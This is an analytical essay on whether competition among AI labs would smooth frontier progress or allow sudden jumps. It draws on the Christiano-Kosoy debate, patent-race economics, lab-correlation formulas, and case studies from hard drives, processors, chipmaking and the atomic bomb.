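In the comments on the November transcript, AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy raised a different problem, which is that the predictions of Christiano's model depend heavily on where one draws the boundary of a field. As she understood it, the model allows big jumps when only a few people work in a field and predicts smooth progress when many do. When a startup beats large companies, a defender of the model can say that the startup's particular problem was uncrowded, even though the software industry was crowded. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers came along, but quite a few were working on flight if one includes balloons and airships. If a small group one day reaches transformative AI through some unexpected "Technology X", the defender can say afterward that hardly anyone had been working on Technology X.

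Christiano replied that if something is obviously very valuable, many people will work on achieving it, using whatever approaches they can see. He wrote that in fields with a lot of spending and impact, most progress is gradual by most measures. He added that nobody had said much about why AI should be an exception, whereas one could make excellent arguments that nuclear weapons were. On this view, a field includes everyone pursuing the same goal, whatever their method. Everyone trying to build software that can write programs is therefore in the same field, including anyone with an unusual idea.

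I think that is a real answer, because one can name the goal before knowing who wins. But it still leaves room for a jump. Christiano accepted that an uncrowded technology sometimes overtakes the best existing one at a task people care a lot about, though he called this a minority of progress. He had also told Yudkowsky that ten competent people might well outperform Google Translate significantly, depending on the economics of translation.

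Another commenter suggested judging startups as a group, including the failures. If they returned 100% a year while the rest of the economy returned 5%, investors would be missing something, which would be evidence against Christiano's model. A 10% return would be an ordinary reward for taking risks. Kosoy answered that progress can be smooth in expectation and still jump in practice. She seems right, since even a fairly priced lottery can make its winner rich overnight.

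Kosoy and Christiano agreed more about how new ideas arrive. Kosoy expected a new idea to change the rate of progress more often than it causes an immediate jump, because turning an idea into something useful takes a lot of work. Christiano said a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. In a small field, nobody pays attention until the new approach has overtaken the old one, but in a big field people typically invest a significant fraction of what the old approach receives well before then. He thought this was true of solar power, digital computers and early automobiles. The exceptions he saw were mostly private projects, where people may do twenty person-years of work before announcing anything, so only outsiders see a jump.

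Kosoy agreed that progress over the next year should be fairly predictable, but she would not be very surprised if a new technology displaced the current one within a decade. She was also not sure that an AI system had to be developed into a commercial product before it could be dangerous.

### How large are single innovations?

Kosoy also suggested that Christiano might have cause and effect reversed. A field that offers many small, valuable improvements attracts many people, because they don't need to be extraordinary to contribute and the work pays, while a field that advances through a few large breakthroughs has room for few people. The number of people in a field would then be a result of smooth progress rather than its cause, and we could infer little from the number working on AI today about whether a large breakthrough lies ahead.

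Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky on this subject in 2008, expects gradual progress for a reason unrelated to the number of competitors or how much they spend. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he writes that one small system is unlikely to suddenly improve itself and take over, because innovation is rarely that "lumpy", or concentrated in a few large advances. He believes that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances.

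Hanson thinks the size of firms has little to do with the size of discoveries. In his view, firms grow large when they have to coordinate work tightly or when it is hard to write a contract for outsiders to do it. An industry of two firms could therefore progress smoothly, and a hundred firms might not prevent a jump in a field where discoveries came in large pieces.

Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI progress is lumpy. Hanson replied that one large earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how large earthquakes generally are, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. He proposed looking at citations, which are spread over papers in nearly the same pattern in most disciplines. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share. This test is indirect, since a small trick that everybody uses may be cited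 as often as a breakthrough. Even if large innovations are rare on average, one could still occur, and Hanson himself names nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as possible examples.

A commenter in Kosoy's thread combined the two approaches in a simple model where how smoothly a field progresses depends on how lumpy its available discoveries are and how much total effort goes into finding them. The commenter thought AI progress would be more continuous in a world of a trillion people. Kosoy asked why it would be more continuous and not just faster.

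Greater effort can make AI progress smoother when jumps are measured in years of progress, without making the jumps in ability any smaller. Suppose that every discovery adds 12 points to an index of AI ability and that the field makes one a year. Each discovery is then worth a year of progress. If much greater effort produces twelve discoveries a year, each one still adds 12 points but is worth only a month of progress at the new rate. People also have only a month to adjust to each discovery, where they used to have a year. The calculation is the same whether the extra effort comes from one lab or fifty.

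### Five labs on one path

Suppose that five labs each spend $50 billion a year improving the same kind of model, and that one small team inside one of them spends $50 million on a different method. The second method gets only 0.02% of the $250 billion total, and nobody else is working on it, so the team might still pull ahead despite the heavy total spending.

If the new method starts out worse than the old one and improves publicly, the other labs can move money to it before it overtakes the old one. Frontier capability then grows faster, but without a jump. If the first working version of the new method already beats the old one, frontier capability jumps despite competition from the other four labs.

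Heavy spending on the old method can even make the jump larger. The chips work for either method, so once the $50 million experiment succeeds, the lab can scale it up 200 times, to $10 billion worth of computing, within weeks. The same thing happened in Go, where a large budget suddenly replaced small ones. Having such chips also helps the other four labs follow, if they can find out what the first one did, so the first lab's lead could easily be short even if the jump is large.

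Suppose instead that all five labs are on the right path, but the next innovation works only when it is complete and is worth a year of progress. Five labs will probably find it sooner than one would. But none of them can sell a partial version, so competition affects when the innovation arrives and which lab gets there first, not how large the step is.

Spending can still soften such a step if some labs have much more hardware than others. Christiano estimated in 2021 that a year of software progress was worth about as much as doubling the hardware. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much computing capacity as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, which at that rate makes up for a year and a half of software progress. If SpaceXAI found an innovation worth one year of software progress, it could still be behind OpenAI, other things being equal. If OpenAI found it first, no rival would have enough extra hardware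 to make up the difference, and the frontier would advance by the full year of progress.

### Spending per path, overlap and the size of innovations

The dispute depends on three quantities that outsiders cannot observe well. The first is how much labs spend on each research method. Labs report what they spend on research or computing, but not how they divide it among methods. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, which was enough to test unusual ideas, but it could also have been used for thousands of small variations on one idea.

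Anywhere from one to five labs can be working on a given research path, depending on how independently they choose what to work on. Labs that copy each other will crowd onto the popular path and leave the others empty, while labs that choose independently will cover more paths with fewer rivals on each.

The size of single innovations limits how much competition and spending can smooth progress. If the largest indivisible advance still to come is worth two months of progress, well-funded labs on the same path can keep the frontier close to its trend, and even a lone lab might. If it is worth five years, the frontier will jump by about that much however many labs are looking for it, unless their combined effort already produces that much progress in an ordinary month.

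## How many independent competitors would smoothing take?

Nobody can calculate how many labs smoothing would take, because outsiders can't measure overlap or the size of the next indivisible advance. But we can work out how the answer changes with each assumption. Economists have had the tools for this since around 1980, when they began to model patent races, in which several firms attempt the same invention and the first to succeed takes the whole reward. The numbers in these examples are chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimated from the AI industry.

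### How long does the winner lead?

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race between identical firms. Each firm pays for research that gives it a constant chance of success per unit of time, so a firm that has failed for two years is no closer to success than when it started. The first firm to succeed wins everything.

Suppose each lab needs 24 months on average to find a particular improvement, which gives it about a 4% chance each month. With *n* labs, the first success comes after 24/*n* months on average, which is 12 months for two labs and 4.8 months for five.

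Loury's race ends when the first lab succeeds, but the length of the lead also depends on when the second one does. If the remaining *n* − 1 labs keep working at the same pace, none of them is any closer to success at that point than at the start. The expected wait for the next success is therefore 24/(*n* − 1) months, which is 24 months with two labs, 6 with five and 2.7 with ten. Most of the benefit comes from the first few rivals, since adding a third lab cuts the expected lead by a year and adding a tenth lab cuts it by about ten days.

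Some leads last much longer than the average. The chance that a lead lasts more than a year is 61% with two labs, 14% with five and 1% with ten. Leads of more than a year are therefore unusual with five labs, but there is a 77% chance of at least one over ten such improvements in a row.

Real labs differ in size, but moderate differences barely change the expected lead. If a lab's chance of success is proportional to its computing capacity, and the five frontier labs have the shares they had at the end of 2025, the expected lead is 6.2 months, compared with 6 months for five equal labs. If one lab had 80% of the same total capacity and the other four had 5% each, the expected lead would be 20 months, almost as long as with two equal labs.

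The number of rivals may also change how hard each lab works. In Loury's model, each firm spends less on research as rivals multiply, because it is less likely to win, but the firms together spend more and the invention comes sooner. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) compares this with a model by Lee and Wilde in which each firm does research faster when it has more rivals. Loury's firms pay the whole cost at the start, while Lee and Wilde's pay as they go and stop as soon as anyone wins, so having more rivals shortens the time each firm has to pay. AI labs do some of both, since they sign multi-year computing contracts but pay salaries monthly.

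The following table shows how these responses change the expected leads, assuming that costs rise with the square of research speed, that labs don't discount future money, and that each lab would need 24 months if there were five.

| Number of labs | Expected lead if effort is fixed | If labs pay up front | If labs pay as they go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 months | 19.2 months | 32 months |
| 5 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
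| 10 | 2.7 months | 3.6 months | 2.5 months |

The pattern survives either way. Two labs leave room for very long leads, and going from five to ten gains only a few months.

A bigger problem is that these models assume past work doesn't bring a lab any closer to finishing. Vickers remarks that they are not really models of races, because past effort matters in a race. At the opposite extreme, every lab is sure to finish between 18 and 30 months after starting, with all dates in that range equally likely. The average is still 24 months, but the expected lead is 12/(*n* + 1) months for *n* labs, which is 4 months for two labs, 2 for five and 1.1 for ten. On average, the leader's margin is therefore smaller with two labs doing predictable engineering than with five that depend on luck.

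Past effort can also discourage the labs that are behind. Vickers finds that in races with several stages, firms compete hardest when they are close to each other, and both reduce their efforts markedly once one has a lead. In versions without uncertainty, a firm that falls far enough behind gives up, so a race that starts with five labs could finish with fewer. In a series of races where the winner of one starts the next from a stronger position, intense competition for customers can make the industry more concentrated over time, while milder competition can lead firms to overtake each other repeatedly. A price war among AI labs could therefore reduce the number of competitors that smoothing depends on.

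### What copying does to the lead

Now suppose that any lab can copy an improvement six months after the first lab makes it. The lead ends when a second lab succeeds by itself or after six months, whichever comes first. If *m* is the expected lead in months without copying, the expected lead with copying is *m*(1 − e^(−6/*m*)) months. This is about 5.3 months for two labs, 3.8 for five and 2.4 for ten.

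The number of labs matters much less when labs can copy each other. Going from two labs to ten shortens the expected lead by 21 months without copying, but by less than three months if copying takes six months. If copying takes only two months, the expected lead is 1.9 months with two labs and 1.4 with ten. Six months may be realistic for AI, since it is close to Z.ai's lag on hacking tests, though that lag does not prove that Z.ai was copying.

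Copying can be quick because knowing that something works helps a great deal. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) cites historians of the transistor, who say that by the end of 1947 perhaps 25 organizations could have made one just from knowing it was possible.

A lab can delay copying by keeping an improvement secret. If it does so for six months and rivals then need another six to copy the improvement, the expected lead rises from 5.3 months to 9.4 with two labs, but only from 2.4 to 2.6 with ten. The lead grows less with ten labs because one of the nine rivals will probably find the improvement while the lab is still keeping it secret.

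All of this concerns the lead. To smooth the frontier, competition has to change which systems labs choose to build.

### Why rivals make waiting expensive

A lab with a partial version of an advance can sell it now or spend six more months on a larger version. Reinganum, who modeled races in which firms can change their plans along the way, points out that a rival can pre-empt a firm at any time. With the same 24-month average, a single rival has a 22% chance of overtaking the waiting lab within six months, and with four rivals the chance that at least one does is 63%.

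This gives the lab a strong reason to sell the partial version. Suppose it earns nothing if a rival releases first. Against one rival, waiting is worthwhile only if the larger version is worth at least 1.3 times as much as the partial one. Against four, it must be worth 2.7 times as much, and against nine, 9.5 times. Few improvements made in six months are that valuable, so a lab with several close rivals should release small improvements early.

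The pressure is weaker if a lab loses less when a rival overtakes it. If the lab still gets half the value of its larger version, the threshold against four rivals drops from 2.7 times to about 1.5. The pressure also depends on whether the rivals are working on the same approach. If each of the four has only a 20% chance of working on it, the chance that one of them overtakes the waiting lab falls from 63% to 17%. The larger version then needs to be worth only 1.2 times as much, so the lab can reasonably wait.

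The same arithmetic applies when a lab decides whether to build the partial version or go straight to the larger one. That decision affects the frontier itself as well as what the public sees.

Smoothing may require only potential competitors, not existing ones. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that under certain conditions a monopolist profits from pre-empting potential competitors to keep its monopoly. Such a firm might release every partial version early, which would keep progress at the frontier smooth even if no other firm came close to it.

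But competition can also push labs toward larger gambles. Dasgupta and Maskin give an example in which a firm's rival has chosen a project whose quality will fall between 4 and 5. The firm can choose a project with the same range or a riskier one with a range of 3 to 6 and the same average. If all qualities in each range are equally likely, the firm wins half the time with either project. But the riskier project gives it a one-in-three chance of a quality above 5, and bad results hurt the firm little because the loser gets nothing anyway. If the winner's reward equals its quality, the riskier project raises the firm's expected reward from 2.33 to 2.61.

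Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that under fairly general conditions competing firms take too much risk. Dasgupta and Stiglitz had earlier found that competing firms may do research too fast and take too little risk. The two results rest on different assumptions about which projects are available, and AI labs probably face both kinds of choice. Competition therefore gives a lab good reason to quickly release a partial version it already has, but it may also make the lab more willing to bet on a project that would produce a large jump in capability if it succeeded.

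### How often is a lab alone on its path?

If each rival independently has a 20% chance of trying a particular path, a lab on that path is alone with probability 0.8 raised to the number of rivals. That probability is 41% with four rivals, 13% with nine and 0.2% with 29.

How popular the path is makes an enormous difference:

| Chance that each rival tries the path | Alone with 4 rivals | Alone with 9 rivals | Alone with 29 rivals |
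|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.6% | 0.03% | almost never |
| 20% | 41% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 81% | 63% | 23% |

With five labs, each can be confident that at least one other is also pursuing the main path, such as training larger versions of current models. On a path that most researchers think is unlikely to work, even with thirty labs, one would be working alone almost a quarter of the time. This supports Yudkowsky's worry about overlap, but only for unpopular paths. If the path to very powerful AI is crowded, as Christiano expects, the top row applies.

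Labs do not choose their research paths independently, and there are economic reasons to expect them to choose similar ones. Dasgupta and Maskin model two research teams that each pick a project from a line. The closer together the projects are, the more likely they are to succeed or fail together. Projects far from the middle cost more because they are unusual. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, while each team cares about being the one to produce it. Dasgupta and Maskin show that the teams choose projects that are more similar than is best for society.

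Suppose two labs each have a 40% chance of making an innovation worth $10 billion, and they split the money if both succeed. If they use the same method and always succeed or fail together, each can expect $2 billion. If one switches to an unrelated but equally promising method, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 40% to 64%, and each lab can expect $3.2 billion. The switch adds $2.4 billion in total, but half of that goes to the other lab. If the unrelated method costs an extra $1.5 billion, neither lab will try it, even though the two labs together would gain from it.

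Adding labs may not widen the search either. *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* discusses Sah and Stiglitz's result that the number of firms in an industry doesn't affect which projects it pursues, provided that successful firms undercut each other's prices until no profit is left. An extra project is then profitable only if every other project fails, regardless of which firm owns the others, so one firm with ten teams would try the same things as ten firms with one team each. The paper shows that this result doesn't hold when firms compete less fiercely on price or form a cartel. It also shows that firms can spread out too much when they can block rivals from a path by getting there first. AI labs do keep some profit, so the number of labs probably has some effect on what they try, but the effect isn't necessarily large.

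### Counting labs that think alike

If five labs hire from the same universities, read the same papers and watch each other's products, they amount to fewer than five independent labs. One way to estimate the effective number is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two labs' choices. It is 0 if their choices are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. If ρ is 0.5, five labs count as 1.7 independent labs, and ten count as only 1.8.

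The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish set it out in 1965. People in one household tend to give similar answers, so a pollster learns less from interviewing five of them than from interviewing five strangers. The average of *n* independent answers has a variance of *v*/*n*, where *v* is the variance of one answer. If every pair of answers has correlation ρ, this variance is multiplied by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. Dividing *n* by that factor gives the number of independent answers whose average would be equally precise.

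*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, however large *n* grows. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), the combined vote of a thousand committee members with a correlation of 0.1 is about as precise as that of ten independent voters. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already found that such upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low".

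| Correlation ρ | 5 labs count as | 10 labs count as | 30 labs count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 30 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

The value of 0.5 is an assumption. The nearest measurements are of AI models, not the labs' research plans. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined the errors of nine models from seven families on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they were worth about two independent judges by Kish's formula. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), the answers of five models had a correlation of about 0.52, which makes them worth 1.6 independent models. Models from different companies evidently have a lot in common, but they could make the same mistakes because they learned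 from much the same text, even if the companies' research plans were quite different.

The formula also assumes that every pair of labs is equally similar. If four labs are identical and a fifth is completely independent of them, the average correlation between pairs is 0.6, and the formula gives 1.5 effective labs even though there are two separate searches. Another limitation is that the formula measures the precision of an average, while the frontier depends on the best result. An unusual lab adds little to an average but may be the only one to find something new.

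Correlation also affects overlap in a way that a single index can't show. Suppose that, for the path each lab tries with probability 20%, all the labs follow the same fashion half the time and choose independently the other half. The correlation between any two labs' choices is then 0.5. If one of five labs is on the path, the chance that it is alone falls from 41% with independent choices to 20%, because the others may have followed the same fashion. But the chance that all five labs ignore the path rises from 33% to 56%, and it never falls below 40%, however many labs there are.

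Vickers measured the effect of correlation on a patent race directly, and his result is less pessimistic. In his model, *n* equally active firms make the first discovery as quickly as *n*^(1−α) independent firms would, where α is 0 for unrelated luck and 1 for identical luck. With α at 0.5, five firms are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, ten to 3.2 and a hundred to ten, and the equivalent number keeps growing without limit as firms are added. His α and Kish's ρ measure different things, so their numbers aren't estimates of the same quantity. But the claim that ten labs are hardly better than five does depend on the choice of formula.

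Vickers also found that when entry is free, greater correlation leads to fewer firms, each doing more research. When firms' luck is similar, a little extra effort does more to decide who wins, so each firm spends more and fewer can make a profit. The small number of frontier labs could therefore be due partly to their similarity, as well as to the cost of chips.

### Different questions need different numbers

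The number of labs needed ranges from two to sixty or more, depending on what they are supposed to prevent. The table treats labs as independent and equal, and keeps the 24-month average from Loury's model.

| Aim | Labs needed |
|---|---|
| Expected lead of at most 6 months, if rivals can copy within 6 months | 2 |
| Expected lead of at most 6 months, without copying | 5 |
| Less than a 5% chance of any lead over a year in ten steps, without copying | 12 |
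| At least a 95% chance of a rival on a path that each lab tries 20% of the time | 15 |
| The same for a path that each lab tries 5% of the time | 60 |
| Dividing an indivisible step | no number is enough |

A handful of labs is about enough to limit any one lab's lead on an approach that everyone knows, especially if copying is quick, but it is far too few to cover the unpopular approaches.

The market will not supply more labs just because smoothing requires them. In Loury's model, new firms enter until there is no profit left. If research is inefficient on a small scale, as frontier training is, entry stops at a finite number of firms. Loury considered that number too high because firms duplicate each other's work and ignore the harm they do to rivals' chances, but someone worried about long leads might want that duplication.

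Extra labs can shrink an indivisible step only if the step is measured in years of ordinary progress, and even then, shrinking it much takes many labs. Suppose that all labs move on to the next step as soon as any lab completes one, so that five labs together complete a step every 4.8 months and ten complete one every 2.4 months. A step ten times the usual size is then worth four years of ordinary progress with five labs and two years with ten. Reducing it to three months would take 80 labs.

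## What do other industries with few firms show?

In the patent-race models, most of the benefit of competition comes from the first few rivals. Economists have found much the same in real industries, from small-town pharmacies to hard disk drives. But nearly all of them measured prices or the average rate of innovation, while the question about AI is about the size of single steps. The same average rate can come from small steps or large ones. A product that improves by 10% a year for ten years ends up as good as one that doesn't improve for nine years and then improves by 159% in the tenth.

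### How soon extra firms stop mattering

Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, counted the doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tire dealers in 202 isolated American towns. They could not observe profits, so they inferred them from town size. Suppose a town needs 800 people to support one dentist. If a second dentist opens when the town reaches 1,600, each still needs only 800 people, so competition has probably not reduced what they earn per patient. If the second doesn't open until the town reaches 2,400, each needs 1,200, presumably because competition has pushed prices down.

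In a version of the estimates that assumes equal fixed costs, two doctors each needed 56% more people than a lone doctor did. A third doctor raised the number needed per doctor by another 11%, a fourth by 2% and a fifth by 8%. Among druggists, the third firm mattered nearly as much as the second, and among plumbers, extra firms hardly mattered. Bresnahan and Reiss concluded that in markets with up to five firms, almost all the change in competitive behavior comes with the second and third firms. Grant, Kesternich and colleagues later advised treating changes in these ratios as signs of competition only from the third entrant on. Following that advice would weaken the evidence about the second firm but not the finding that the effect soon levels off.

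Adding one more firm can stop making much difference while prices are still well above those in a market with many firms. Bresnahan and Reiss telephoned tire dealers and found a median price of $53.90 per tire in towns with one dealer, $52.90 with three and $49.80 with five. In the San Francisco Bay Area, which had many dealers, the median was $43.20. After adjusting for quality and brand, they could not distinguish prices in towns with three, four and five dealers, but all three groups charged well above the urban price. Having fifty AI labs might therefore change a lot even if adding a sixth would change little.

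New-car dealers were an exception to the usual pattern, in that the fourth dealer in a town seemed to increase competition more than expected. The fourth was typically a second General Motors dealer, and so the first to sell nearly the same cars as an existing dealer. For AI, this supports counting the labs pursuing the same research path, as well as the labs in the industry.

Hard disk drives are a closer comparison, since they improved quickly and the industry shrank from about a dozen global makers to three in 20 years. In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, Igami and Uetake (2020) modeled firms that take turns, in random order, choosing whether to invest in better production, buy a rival, leave the industry or carry on as before. They estimated demand and production costs from sales and market shares, then estimated the costs of investing and merging that best explained what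 the firms had done.

In their draft of the study, Igami and Uetake (2016) report that a firm's probability of investing rises steeply as the number of firms goes from one to three, and then mostly levels off. Firms invest because they fear being overtaken if they wait, as in the patent-race models. In their summary for the LSE Business Review, they say the effect tapers off at four or five firms. When there are many firms, a strong one has little reason to care whether its thirteenth competitor survives, and a weak one may be about to quit anyway.

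In the hard-drive industry's early years, and among its most productive firms, investment kept rising as rivals were added, though by less each time. In later years, and among weak firms, it often fell. Frontier AI labs are strong firms in a growing market, so adding rivals may keep raising investment for longer than it did in the maturing hard-drive industry. However, these estimates come from a model fitted to only six mergers, and nobody observed the industry with both three and ten firms in the same year.

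Igami and Uetake (2019, slides) also simulated different merger rules. The industry made about 45 innovations if regulators never blocked a merger, and about 50 if they blocked mergers once six or fewer firms remained. But the average level of the best technology rose by only 0.13, on a scale where one innovation moves a firm up by one. This suggests that most of the extra innovations came from firms catching up. The comparison is a weak test, because the strictest rule raised the average number of firms only from 5.8 to 6.5.

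A more serious limitation for the AI question is that the study cannot show whether the amount of data stored per square inch would have jumped with fewer makers. Increases in this density were the main reason hard drives improved, and the industry's rule of thumb was that density doubled about every 12 months. Igami and Uetake assume that density follows a steady trend whatever the firms do, and they define innovation as an improvement in a firm's productivity relative to that trend.

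Other evidence on hard drives gives no sign that progress stopped as firms disappeared. *Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry* (Wu, 2011) reports that the average desktop drive held 14 gigabytes in early 2000 and 792 in late 2010, which works out to a doubling about every 22 months, while its price fell from $94 to $46. These figures don't show how smooth progress was between those dates. *Mergers and Innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2018) examines research spending, patents, new products and costs after the industry went from five makers to three. Seagate's results on these measures improved, and Western Digital's were mixed.

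Which firms remain also matters. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2013), an earlier study of hard drives from 1981 to 1998, found that established makers adopted new products later than entrants did. Their reluctance to compete with their own existing products explained at least 51% of the delay. An AI lab with a profitable model on sale has the same reason to hold back a partial improvement, whereas a newcomer has no existing sales to lose. Progress may therefore be smoother with five labs that include a newcomer than with five that all have large revenues to protect.

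### Tough competition can widen the gap

The number of firms is only one way to measure competition. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) used profit margins, reasoning that firms facing tougher competition earn less on each sale. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Their sample covered 311 London-listed companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994.

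As competition increased, innovation first rose and then fell. The study's preferred estimate puts the peak where margins averaged about 5% of sales, after subtracting the cost of capital. Its coefficients imply that an industry with 10% margins would produce 36% fewer weighted patents than one at the peak, and an industry with 1% margins would produce 31% fewer.

Successful innovation can change how much competition there is, so Aghion and colleagues also used changes in competition that came from government policy, including the privatizations under Margaret Thatcher, the European single market and antitrust interventions in particular industries. The inverted-U curve barely changed. Later work on Dutch industry also found an inverted U, according to the literature review in *An empirical model of fleet modernization* (2024).

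Aghion and colleagues explain the shape with a model of two firms. When the firms are level, tough competition keeps both firms' profits low, so each tries hard to get ahead. A firm that is behind tries less hard, because catching up would only return it to competition in which neither firm earns much. In the model, industries therefore spend more time with one firm ahead as competition gets tougher. The British data fit this prediction, since the average productivity gap between an industry's most productive firm and the others was larger where competition was tougher.

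Like Vickers's races with several stages, this is a reason to doubt that fierce competition keeps leads short. But the study cannot show whether five labs are better than three, because every industry in its model has two firms and its data measure margins, not the number of competitors. Patent counts are also weak evidence of whether progress came in large or small steps.

### Intel with and without AMD

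*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) provides some direct evidence on how large improvements are when few firms compete. It covers PC processors from 1993 through 2004, when Intel and AMD together had 95% of the market. The speed of Intel's best processor rose by an average of 10.2% a quarter, and AMD's by 11%. Nearly a fifth of quarters brought gains of more than 20%, while more than a fifth brought none. The largest gains came from major redesigns, such as Intel's move from the 486 to the Pentium.

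Performance doubled about every seven quarters, so a 20% gain in one quarter was equivalent to five and a half months of progress in three months. A single quarter would have needed a 64% gain to put the frontier a year ahead of its trend. The standard deviation of the quarterly gains was only slightly above their average, so that would have been an extreme outlier. With two main competitors, then, progress was uneven, but most jumps were equivalent to only a few months of progress.

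Goettler and Gordon simulated the processor market with Intel alone, but they studied how fast processors would have improved, not how smoothly. They estimated that without AMD, processor quality would have improved 4.2% faster. Processors do not wear out, so a monopolist has to keep improving them to persuade owners to upgrade. Intel would also have charged 50% more, which would have made each upgrade more profitable. Consumers would still have been worse off, by about $12 billion a year.

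That result does not transfer well to AI. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases replaced an older machine, whereas AI companies mostly rent out their models by the month or by use, so their customers do not own last year's version. Goettler and Gordon also found that Intel would have innovated more slowly as a monopolist if new customers had arrived fast enough. AI has been gaining customers quickly, so it seems closer to this case, in which competition speeds up innovation.

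Goettler and Gordon's findings about copying are more useful. Intel and AMD licensed much of their technology to each other. When they simulated two equally strong firms with this much copying, the firms were usually tied or one step apart, with each step worth about 20% in quality. Without copying, a firm gave up once it fell seven steps behind, which was about three years of progress at the pace of the time. The leader then slowed down too, because it no longer had a serious challenger. Innovation was fastest, at 11.2% above the monopoly rate, when copying was at 40% of its estimated strength.

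So a second competitor may stay in the race only if it can learn from the first. But in the model every innovation is one step, and firms affect only how often steps occur. The model therefore supports a claim about how long leads last, and is not evidence that competition makes the steps smaller.

In the actual history, too, the frontier improved steadily with the same firm in front. By the average quality of the chips each company sold, AMD did not catch up with Intel until mid-2000, more than seven years into the data. AMD kept reaching each level of quality after Intel had moved on to the next, so the seven years is not how long it took to match a given Intel chip. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) contrasts Intel's almost 50 years of dominance with the hard drive industry, where the leading maker changed several times in 40 years.

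### Fewer chipmakers, no sudden jump

Chip manufacturing has become even more concentrated than processor design. The industry names each generation of its technology by a length in nanometers, and smaller numbers mean denser chips. More than twenty companies made chips at the 130-nanometer generation in the early 2000s, and roughly a dozen at 45 nanometers later that decade. When GlobalFoundries gave up its 7-nanometer process in 2018, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel remained at the leading edge.

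Transistor density grew more slowly as competitors dropped out, and it did not jump. TSMC reported that its 5-nanometer generation was 1.8 times as dense as its 7-nanometer generation, a gain that took about two years. The next generation was up to 1.7 times as dense again and took more than two and a half years. At those rates, the time needed to double density rose from a little over two years to about three and a half. The trend in cost per transistor is harder to establish because manufacturers do not publish what each customer pays, and people in the industry dispute whether the cost has fallen much since the early 2010s.

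The drop in the number of competitors may not have caused the slowdown. Each generation was harder and more expensive to develop than the last, which would slow progress and drive companies out.

Leads among the surviving chipmakers have lasted about three years. Intel began selling chips with three-dimensional transistors in 2012, and TSMC followed in 2015. Intel then tried to make its next generation 2.7 times as dense as its 14-nanometer chips, an unusually large step. It had planned to finish around 2016 but did not reach volume production until 2019. TSMC had been making chips of similar density since 2018. TSMC moved to 5 nanometers in 2020, and Intel shipped its first comparable chips in late 2023. Samsung's announced dates were closer to TSMC's, but its chips were less dense.

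Intel's failed step shows how competitors can smooth progress. Had Intel been the only manufacturer, the highest available transistor density would have stayed flat for about five years and then risen 2.7-fold at once. But TSMC introduced intermediate generations in 2017 and 2018, so customers could buy steadily denser chips while Intel was stuck. Three competitors were enough because they were all trying to increase density and TSMC had chosen smaller steps. If TSMC had also tried the large step and failed, it would have smoothed progress much less.

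Leads that come from better methods should be shorter in AI than in chipmaking. A chipmaker that falls behind has to develop a new manufacturing process and equip factories for it, while an AI lab can often use the chips it already has.

All three chipmakers also depend on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns. These machines use extreme-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 nanometers in the previous generation. Only ASML brought such a machine to market, many years later than the industry had hoped. If a monopoly over an essential tool always led to jumps in the final product, chip density should have jumped when the machines entered production around 2019.

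It did not, because chipmakers had worked around the delay by printing each fine layer in several passes with the older machines. TSMC made its first 7-nanometer chips entirely this way, then introduced extreme-ultraviolet light on a few layers and used it more widely in the next generation. Customers therefore received a fourteenfold reduction in wavelength as a series of ordinary improvements. ASML also sold to all three companies, so none of them had the new tool to itself.

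AI labs may smooth some large advances in the same way, if they can get part of the benefit from an older method while they wait for a new one, and then introduce the new one gradually. That depends more on whether such a substitute exists than on the number of labs.

### Why the atomic bomb was abrupt

The first atomic bomb seems to have been a large jump in capability in a field with few competitors. Several countries had nuclear research programs during the Second World War, but only the United States, with British help, paid for a full-scale effort to build a bomb. The uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 weighed about 4.4 tons and released as much energy as about 15,000 tons of TNT, or about 3,400 times its own weight. The heaviest conventional bombs of the war released less energy than their own weight in TNT.

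The physics of a chain reaction explains this jump better than the lack of competitors does. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Let *k* be the average number of further splits that each split causes. If *k* is less than 1, a single split leads to an average of 1/(1 − *k*) splits in total, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If *k* is 2, the number of splits doubles with each generation. After about 80 doublings, which take less than a millionth of a second, nearly a kilogram of uranium has split, about as much as split in the Hiroshima bomb.

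A half-finished bomb with too little uranium to sustain a chain reaction is not a nuclear explosive at all. A rival that had spent half as much could not have fielded a bomb worth 100 tons of TNT a year earlier. Christiano's argument fails here at its first premise, because the partial version had almost no military value regardless of how many competitors there were.

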